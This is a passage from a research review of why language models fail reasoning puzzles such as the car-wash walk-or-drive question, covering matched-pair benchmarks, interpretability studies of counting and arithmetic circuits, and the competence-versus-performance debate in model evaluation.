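The high correlations alone don't rule out a constraint that reduces the influence of distance, because a curve half as steep as another can still correlate with it perfectly. The shift also wasn't exactly constant. For Qwen3-4B, it was −13.9 at 10 meters but averaged −10.1. The crossing points are better evidence against a gate. Six of the seven car wash curves crossed from "walk" to "drive", which a flat curve below zero would never do. The models had to answer immediately, so the curves don't show what they would answer after reasoning.

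The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, or how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase. In these cases, the shift was usually large enough to produce the right answer at every price or distance tested. A model can therefore do well on many hidden constraints without treating any of them as a gate.

### From "mechanism" to behavior

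According to its project page, an earlier version of *The Model Says Walk* aimed to "diagnose the mechanism" and reported that distance had 9 to 38 times as much causal influence on the decision as the goal. The revised paper is more cautious and describes its claims as "behavioral."

The 9-to-38 figure came from replacing phrases in the question and measuring how much the score changed, and it depends heavily on the replacements. Li and colleagues got ratios in that range by changing "100m" to "100km" and the car wash errand to buying a coffee. When they used vaguer phrases, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio for the same six models fell to between 1.2 and 19. The ratio was 0.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, which they added in the revised paper, so changing the goal had twice the effect of changing the distance. Changing 100 meters to 100 kilometers is also far more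 extreme than changing the errand, which makes the two effects hard to compare. In the revised paper, Li and colleagues treat these results only as a rough guide.

The sweeps show how answers depend on the distance and the errand, but they don't reveal a mechanism either, because more than one internal process could produce the same curves. When Li and colleagues call an answer "right for the wrong reason", they mean only that it stays the same when the constraint is removed.

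### From one question to a hundred pairs

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. The prompts combine four kinds of misleading cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with five kinds of hidden constraint. These constraints require that an object be present, that the proposed means be able to do the job, that a precondition hold, that a business offer the service, or that a step or time window not have been missed.

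Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on HOB's Active questions. They did worst on questions where an object had to be present, such as the car at the car wash, averaging 61.5%. Their averages on the other kinds ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

HOB is less useful for measuring selectivity because its Removed questions often changed much more than the constraint. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs met the researchers' later standard for a close match.

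They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 tighter pairs. In one pair, the object to be moved changes from a couch to a lamp. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the better action. Two auditors also checked that only the intended fact had changed. These rules removed a good deal of ambiguity, but they also excluded the car wash question itself (scenario A1-001 in HOB), which was among 15 candidates that failed validation even after a rewrite.

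Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labeled options. The last column gives their accuracy on the 16 Active questions in which an object had to be present.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
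| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

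All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so their accuracy on Active questions overstated how well they could tell when a constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every Active question correctly but ranked fourth in selectivity. For 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the constraint-respecting action in both versions. GPT-OSS-120B did the same for 19 pairs, and for another 14 it usually ignored the constraint in both versions.

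Only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded the human raters' selectivity of 0.87. The comparison favors people because the researchers chose the questions using the same human ratings.

The models missed constraints most often when an object had to be present. The ten models averaged 73% accuracy on those Active questions, compared with 92% or more on every other kind. When asked about walking across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time. They were about equally likely to apply absent constraints for all five kinds. Li and colleagues had not planned this breakdown in advance and call it exploratory, but it matches what they found with HOB. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) found a similar weakness with other objects. Eight models averaged 40% on five questions such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street.

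Adding a clause that stated the constraint, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry, helped the models that had most often missed it. Compared with an irrelevant clause of the same length, it raised Llama 4 Scout's Active accuracy by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. These models could evidently use the constraint when the prompt stated it.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If a model overlooks a condition, an obvious remedy is to tell it to look for one. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models. The prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, a list of the conditions that the goal required, or a breakdown of the goal into steps or resources. The only gain in selectivity that survived correction for multiple tests was 0.04, for DeepSeek R1 when it was asked to break down the goal. Half of the 12 estimates, one for each combination of prompt and model, were negative.

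A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 apply absent constraints much more often, and selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Active accuracy barely changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

On HOB, listing conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on Active questions, where the prompt was supposed to help, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The whole improvement came from other questions, mainly the Removed ones. GPT-5.4 improved on both Active and Removed questions, so its gain on HOB is harder to dismiss. On CORE-100, however, the same prompt left its Active accuracy almost unchanged and raised p_R by 0.05. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute these conflicting results to any single difference between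 the benchmarks.

They explain the lack of an Active gain by noting that GPT-5.4 was already near the maximum. Its overall score was, but it was getting more than half of the object-must-be-present questions wrong, and these accounted for nearly all its Active errors. There was a lot of room for improvement on these questions, but the prompt didn't improve the results.

The answer format may be part of the reason. CORE-100 calls for the chosen letter on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason privately first has to answer before it lists any conditions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives evidence that this order matters.

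Jo's earlier experiment used a prompt called STAR, borrowed from interview coaching, which asks for the situation, task, action and result in that order. The prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the car wash question from 0% to 85%. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct trials, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

The follow-up used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With STAR alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials of a verification run. Jo then placed STAR inside a working interview-coaching product's prompt, which had more than 60 lines and included instructions such as "Lead with specifics". Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. In one case the model opened with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk.", and then wrote a full STAR analysis that correctly identified the constraint.

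These results make the order of answering a plausible cause, but the longer prompt differed in many other ways. Jo also tested only one question, and never a version where the car wasn't needed. A model that would write "get the car to the car wash" even when the errand was to buy a gift card would have scored just as well.

### When the grader makes the same mistake

A model that grades the answers can also apply a constraint where it doesn't belong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses whose choices they already knew. When the grading instructions contained only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly.

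In another version, the instructions also mentioned the constraint from the Active question, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. The grader then marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. Anyone relying on those grades would conclude that the models constantly applied constraints that weren't there.

In a follow-up, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, three of the same researchers (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) mainly studied models' internal activity but also tested similar prompts on an earlier set of pairs drawn from HOB. The prompts lowered accuracy on Removed questions by 40 points or more on average, while Active accuracy hardly changed. On CORE-100, most effects were only a few points. The grading fault described above could produce a large apparent drop, and so could loosely matched pairs. The CORE-100 figures are more trustworthy because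 a fixed program read each choice directly.

### Is the distance simply too noticeable?

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to "salience bias", in which noticeable details such as numbers lead a model to calculate and overlook what the task requires. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the problem in each with numbers. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, objected and declined to help only 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

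This fits the distance sweeps and the effect of weaker cues on HOB. But the low scores aren't an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had made a strong model fail.

They also argue that models have the necessary knowledge but suppress it. To test this, they took cases in which four models had noticed the problem and helped anyway, then asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new answers were right. But a model that had already noticed the problem was likely to recognize it again. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the cases where a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's responses and more than half of those from several other models.

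Wu and colleagues found that telling models to first check whether a request was possible substantially improved their scores. But every request in the test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The improvement could therefore reflect better judgment or just more objections.

### Later models

Newer models were still getting the car wash question wrong in May 2026. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) ran 51 single trials in consumer chat apps, and 21 failed. The question was worded slightly differently, with a dirty car and a carwash 100 feet away. Claude Opus 4.7 passed, while Kimi K2.6 failed with and without extended thinking.

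For OpenAI's models, the thinking setting mattered more than the version. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, so they hardly count as four independent failures. With thinking on, all except GPT-5.4 passed. Extra thinking didn't help Qwen3.6-Plus, which failed in all three of its modes. Each result comes from one attempt, and when Wunderlich repeated the test, the results showed that one attempt can be unreliable.

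DeepSeek R1's failure in April was unusual. R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". In May it still called the question a riddle but kept the right answer. Horrocks doesn't know whether DeepSeek had trained the model on the question or improved it in some other way, and raises the same doubt about Claude's passes.

That doubt grows with each new model, because the question and its answer are now widely available online. A model that has learned to answer "drive" to this question may be no better at questions about tires or rental cars. Matched pairs partly guard against this, because a memorized "drive" is wrong when the person is going to the car wash only for a gift card.

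## Can a strategy inferred from errors be confirmed inside the model?

Li and colleagues' car wash curves fit more than one internal process, and so does a well-known error with decimals. Some older models choose 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. They might be comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers, since 11 is more than 8. Or they might be reading the numbers as software versions, since version 9.11 comes after version 9.8. Both strategies choose the same number in every pair of decimals, so testing more pairs without context can't show which one a model uses. It can only rule out other strategies, such as choosing the number with more digits, which would pick 9.08 over 9.9.

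Changing a question's context might help test an inferred strategy. A model that reads the numbers as versions could answer correctly once the question mentions meters. Researchers can also look for mechanistic evidence by examining the model's internal activity and, ideally, altering that activity to see whether the answer changes.

### What researchers can measure and change

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives every earlier token a weight and "attends" most to the tokens with the largest weights. Each layer also contains thousands of neurons, which work on one token at a time.

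A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to something recognizable, such as being about 40 characters into a line. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, researchers usually train a second program to separate the activity into features. They then work out what each feature represents from the texts that activate it.

A probe can show only that the model's internal activity contains some information. Ablation removes part of that activity to test whether the model needs it. Patching replaces activity with a recording of the model's activity on another text. If a pattern represents a count of 42, swapping in the pattern for 30 should make the model behave as if the count were 30. Patching is a more demanding test than ablation because the model has to change in a specific way, not just perform worse.

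### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a line within its width

Many emails, court rulings and code files have lines of limited width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only tokens, without character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in such text.

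In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42, which leaves room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten, including the space before it and the period, so the model should start a new line.

The model first estimates the character count. Attention heads in the first layer multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, the average token length, then adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the result, but probes trained on the count at that point are still typically off by about five characters.

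Ten features represent the character count, each active over a range, such as about 35 to 55 characters or about 45 to 65. Together they trace a twisting curve on which nearby counts lie close together. The model stores the width of each earlier line on a similar curve, at that line's line-break token.

Certain attention heads then compare the two quantities. A simplified version with two dimensions shows how this can work. Place each count i on a circle of radius 1 at the angle ai, where a is a small constant, and each line width k at the angle ak. How strongly a head attends depends on the dot product of the two points, which here is the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first rotates the counts forward by aε, the result is

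match = cos(a(k − i − ε))

The match is strongest when k − i = ε, so the head responds when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. This would not work as well if the counts were represented along a straight line, because the product of i and k would keep growing as i increased, with no peak near the end of the line.

One of these heads gave similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remained, but the model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes such cases. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents the two in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, a place that needed a line break scored higher than one that didn't about 91% of the time.

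To check the account, they removed the part of the model's activity that represents the character count. This substantially worsened its predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" passage with the average activity for other counts, which changed whether the model started a new line. The same tests gave similar results for the number of characters remaining.

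These interventions support the account better than probes could. A linear probe had predicted the character count almost perfectly, even though the model stores the count on a curve, not a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues had begun with probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Their account still has gaps, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines of text.

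### An illusion built from the mechanism

Researchers usually find an error and then look for the strategy behind it, as they did with the Hermann grid. Gurnee and colleagues instead used the mechanism to predict an error.

The researchers first found that some counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, attended instead to "@@" in git diffs (listings of code changes), where it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the line break. They therefore inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage, where it means nothing, without changing the length of the line.

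The model originally gave a line break a probability of 0.79. With "@@" in the passage, the heads split their attention between "@@" and the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably.

Any odd string might have had this effect, so Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most changed the probability of a line break only moderately, and it usually remained the most likely next token. A few had a much larger effect, including ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@", and most of these look like code or separators. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away tended to have a larger effect.

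The illusion also worked when a prompt asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. If the part after "@@" was longer than the other piece, the model chose the other piece, as expected if it had started measuring at the "@@". The order of the options made no difference.

The correlation has another possible explanation. A string such as "}}" might lead the model to treat the text as code rather than wrapped prose, which would also make a line break less likely. Strings that look like code might both have this effect and draw attention away from the line break. To separate the two effects, researchers could insert "@@" while holding the heads' attention at its original values. If the model then predicted the line break again, the evidence for the counting explanation would be much stronger.

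Gurnee and colleagues call the result a "visual illusion" but do not claim a direct analogy with human vision. They suggest that the model may be misapplying something it learned about "@@" in code. People similarly misapply a depth cue in the Ponzo illusion, although the mechanisms could be entirely different.

### The same counting in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so others have looked for the counting curve in models that anyone can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters and tested several model families. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in character position that a probe explained at the best layer.

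| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across four sizes | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2 model, which has several times as many parameters. T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more.

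A probe is not enough to confirm a strategy, as the two Pythia models show. Probes could read the character position about equally well in both, but the larger model placed line breaks correctly far more often. The smaller one may have had the information without using it well. T-Tech describes the probe results as correlational.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar helix, or corkscrew, in Llama-3.1-8B and intervened on it. When they removed the three directions that contain it, the model's line breaks became much less accurate at every line width they tested. Removing three random directions had little or no effect.

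The mechanism also seems to serve tasks other than wrapping text. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to write sentences with a given number of words. They found three attention heads whose combined output grew as the sentence approached its target length. The same heads were active near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets and table cells.

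In one test, researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and had it predict where a third would end. They then replaced the activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then tended to end the third string at about the shorter length. The attention heads compared position and length using the same geometry as those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so at least this part of the account applies to more than one model.

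### How models do sums

A child with a subtraction bug departs from a procedure taught at school. The comparison with language models would be misleading if models never followed such a procedure, and two studies suggest that some don't when they answer immediately.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 and two older model families on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". By patching one component at a time, they found the circuit, or set of components, that matters most for the answer. They measured how much of the model's performance the circuit could account for with

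F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_whole − N_none)

N is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any token. The subscripts show which components work normally, while the rest are held at their average activity. F averaged 0.96, so the circuit alone recovered 96% of the gap in N between the model with every component held at its average and the full model.

In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons accounted for most of the layer's contribution to the answer. Many responded to simple patterns. For example, one was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Small contributions from many neurons add up to favor 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, though no single neuron computes it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

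They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that matched the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other sums. The partial drop is consistent with several heuristics supporting each answer.

The study explains correct answers better than errors. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit using only problems that the model got right. To study its mistakes, they compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong answers had more relevant neurons behind them, not fewer as the researchers first suspected, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This suggests where the model will be unreliable, but unlike a subtraction bug, it doesn't predict the digits of the wrong answer.

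Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. The estimate is about 92, and 6 + 9 ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

Under this account, a failure in the last-digit path should produce an answer close to 95 that ends in the wrong digit, and a rough estimate that is off by ten should produce 85 or 105. A child who forgot to carry the 1 would also write 85, so that answer alone would not show which method the model had used. An answer of 105 would be harder to explain as a forgotten carry.

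Anthropic's researchers tested part of this account by interfering with the paths. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit didn't change, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The two paths appear to be separate, as the account requires, but the account doesn't fully predict what happens when one is damaged.

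The model's own description did not help to confirm how it added. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. Its description is therefore evidence about how people explain sums. The same doubt applies to the reasons models gave for walking to the car wash, such as saving fuel.

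Llama 3.1 8B uses a related method to calculate with months. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the model finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It represents each number by its remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. These remainders lie on circles in the model's activity, and the researchers could change the month the model named by moving the activity around the circles. They acknowledge that this required changes many times larger than any that occur naturally, which leaves the account incomplete.

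### Letters and decimals

Many models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two r's. The popular explanation is that they receive tokens rather than letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives a version of this explanation, in which language models lack the concept of a letter.

An example in *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) shows that tokenization can't fully explain why models miscount letters. The paper notes that models typically receive "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry", and suggests that the split may affect the count. But the model in the example still counted two r's after writing out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, when the separate letters were already in its context. GPT-4 had also spelled almost every word correctly in McCoy and colleagues' tests.

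*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested letter counting in small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models almost always gave the same number, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly. Their answers alone gave no sign that any of them had counted the letters.

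Evidence from inside these models suggests that they have part of the ability to count but lose the result before they answer. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) summarizes the letter-counting result as a correct count that appears in the early or middle layers and is suppressed later. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes errors in counting repeated tokens to "routing", meaning that the model fails to pass information on to its answer.

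Researchers can test whether suppression causes an error by intervening on the model. If it does, switching off the components responsible for the suppression should restore the right answer for many words.

One informal intervention points to another cause. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the launch announcement of an AI research organization, a reader describes asking a Llama model how many "rs" are in "berry". The model answered zero. The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

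The model seems to have misread the question rather than failed to count. But only one word was tested, and the effect was not compared with that of suppressing unrelated neurons. Disturbing a model that is undecided between two answers can change its choice for reasons that have nothing to do with rupees. Asking about "the letter r" in many words, with and without the suppression, would be a better test.

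The original "strawberry" question is a less useful test of newer models. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 leading models answered it correctly but still failed on some made-up or misspelled words. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question. The examples are a handful of screenshots that the researchers collected while trying to make the models fail, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

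*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that its error in comparing 9.8 and 9.11 depends on the prompt's format. The main comparison was between the plain question and the same question with "Q:" in front. This dependence is already evidence against a simple lack of ability, since both prompts contain the same numbers. The study then repaired the error by intervening on attention heads, which supports the claim that those heads affect the answer.

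The study doesn't show whether the model treated the numbers as software versions or compared 11 with 8. It labels some of the model's features "Length confusion" and "Error blocker", but these names only record someone's interpretation of when the features are active. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of position features were often plausible but missed what the features did. To support the version-number account, researchers would need to find activity that also appears when the model processes text about software releases, and show that removing it corrects the comparison of decimals.

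### Finding a mechanism and explaining an error

A mechanism can be real without causing the model's mistakes. If it does cause them, correcting it should turn wrong answers into right ones, but mechanisms often fail this test. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined errors in which models gave a mathematical answer the wrong sign. The most influential attention head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the layers of neurons, and removing it did not correct any answers.

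The same study shows that researchers can also overlook a component if they measure only its direct contribution to the answer. In Google's Gemma model, some late attention heads contributed nothing directly, but removing them changed the model's preference between answers in one task because they acted through later layers of neurons.

Todd and colleagues' work on line breaks is the clearest cautionary example. Llama-3.1-8B initially placed line breaks an average of 13.5 characters from the right position, and its helix was somewhat irregular. That irregularity is an obvious explanation for the errors. The researchers trained the model to make the helix more regular, without rewarding it for correct line breaks, and the average error fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

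A further test by Todd and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation. When they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. They found the same pattern with months. Llama answered every question correctly when the starting month's number plus the number of months to add was 12 or less, but it answered only 36.3% correctly across all questions, where totals went up to 96. Training its number circles towards their ideal shape raised accuracy to 73.3%, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%.

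The training must therefore have changed something besides the shapes it targeted. On the months task, Todd and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. What those directions represent is still unknown.

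## When is the test, not the model, the source of the failure?

An experiment on a model's internals can explain an error only if the model caused it. Sometimes the test is at fault, for example when a puzzle has no solution or the answer key is wrong. Psychologists who study infants and animals have dealt with this problem for decades, because their subjects can't say what they know.

### What a failed test leaves open

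When researchers test for an ability, they assume that a system with the ability will pass unless something else interferes. A researcher who concludes from a failure that the ability is missing therefore needs a reason to think that nothing else interfered.

Suppose systems without an ability fail a test 95% of the time, and systems with it fail 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely from a system that lacks the ability as from one that has it. If an awkward answer format makes capable systems fail 80% of the time, that ratio drops to 95/80, or about 1.2, and a failure is almost no evidence that the ability is missing.

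Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied to machines the distinction psychologists make between what someone knows (competence) and what they do (performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, partly because people make mistakes in languages they know perfectly well. Native English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed", and most of them struggle with a sentence like "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked" because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

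Infants have poor control of their hands, so they may drop a favorite toy even if they know it will fall. Psychologists therefore tested this knowledge with puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in midair. Infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall and that dropping toys is a poor test of what they know.

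A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar that lets signers build longer sentences. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this result made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

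Firestone draws three guidelines from studies of image classifiers much older than today's models. One is to give machines human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a classifier call a cat a dog. When researchers designed the changes to fool classifiers that processed the picture through a model of the human retina, the altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them briefly often called them dogs.

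Another way to check whether the test is at fault is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But a classifier has to pick from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, the people's choices matched the classifier's more often than chance.

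The last guideline is to fit the task to each system. People can recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops suddenly. Classifiers shown the same pieces got worse only gradually, but those pieces had come from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces using the classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy dropped suddenly too. Some researchers had taken the earlier result as a basic difference in how people and classifiers see.

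As with Nim, one difference did not seem to come from the test. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-classifying networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. The networks stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, the best network did no better after a million training examples, while people learned it from six. Sharper human eyesight could not explain the gap, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Ducklings and bees can learn similar tasks, so the task was not tailored to people. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep, though another test could still overturn that conclusion.

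### Auxiliary factors in language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. If a model does well, they ask whether it has memorized the answers. If it does badly, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this conclusion "auxiliary oversight" when it ignores auxiliary factors, which are things outside the ability being tested that affect the result. (They also criticize "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to dismiss a model's success because its method differs from a person's.)

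They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor. The most familiar is an extra demand that the task makes. To find out whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better or compare the probabilities it gives to the two. Hu and Frank (2024) did both and found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar requires an additional skill, which a small model may lack even if it uses the grammar correctly.

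A model may also have too little computation to reach the answer. The best-known example is the effect of writing a chain of thought, but Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can do extra processing without writing anything. In one test sentence, someone who put glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more rounds it switched to "glow sticks". The question and the model's weights stayed the same.

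Millière and Rathkopf call the remaining kind mechanistic interference. For example, Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. The network developed a general method but also kept answers it had memorized, which kept causing errors on new sums until later in training.

This last category needs the most caution because almost any systematic failure could be described as an ability plus interference. For example, one could say that models can read altered riddles perfectly well but that their memory of the famous version interferes. A tester can change a question's format or allow more time, but interference is part of the model that people use. Nanda and colleagues had evidence from inside the network that the general method existed, and without such evidence, calling an error interference only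 describes it more favorably.

### Nested grammar: training for people but not for models

When one clause sits inside another, it can separate a subject from its verb. In "The rat that the cats that the boy feeds chase is fast", "is" goes with "rat", "chase" with "cats" and "feeds" with "boy". Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on tests of agreement between distant subjects and verbs in nested clauses. This seemed to show the models could not handle nesting the way people do.

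Millière and Rathkopf recount a reply by Lampinen (2023), who noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences with no preparation. Lampinen therefore put a few examples in the prompt to stand in for the people's training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

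The original comparison was unfair even if the examples taught the models the grammar instead of revealing that they already had it, because the people's training would then have taught them too. A handful of examples is also unlikely to teach a model how English clauses nest. They could more easily teach it a shortcut that happens to fit the test sentences. Using examples with a different construction from the test sentences would help rule this out, since the model would have to rely on what it already knew about the tested construction.

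Worked examples don't always help, as ChatGLM3-6B's results on HANS show. But when they do close a performance gap, as in Lampinen's experiment, that gap is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Shuffled alphabets: is counting part of the task?

If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models could match or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a different order. Accuracy fell, and they concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

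Suppose the new alphabet begins K, D, V, P, G, W, B, L. If KDV changes to KDG, then PGW should change to PGL, because L is two places after W, as G is after V. Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that solving such problems requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly unless they could run code. On this view, the models could identify the analogy but miscounted.

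Millière and Rathkopf largely side with Webb and colleagues. They accept that people also have to keep track of how many places to move. But people can look back at the printed alphabet, so counting is less of an obstacle for them.

Whether counting is a side demand depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that models can recognize when two changes follow the same rule, counting is a separate skill, and a fair test would provide each letter's position or ask for the rule in words. If the claim is that models can apply such rules in any alphabet, counting is part of the ability, and failing to count is evidence against the claim. Lewis and Mitchell's result is better evidence against the second claim than against the first.

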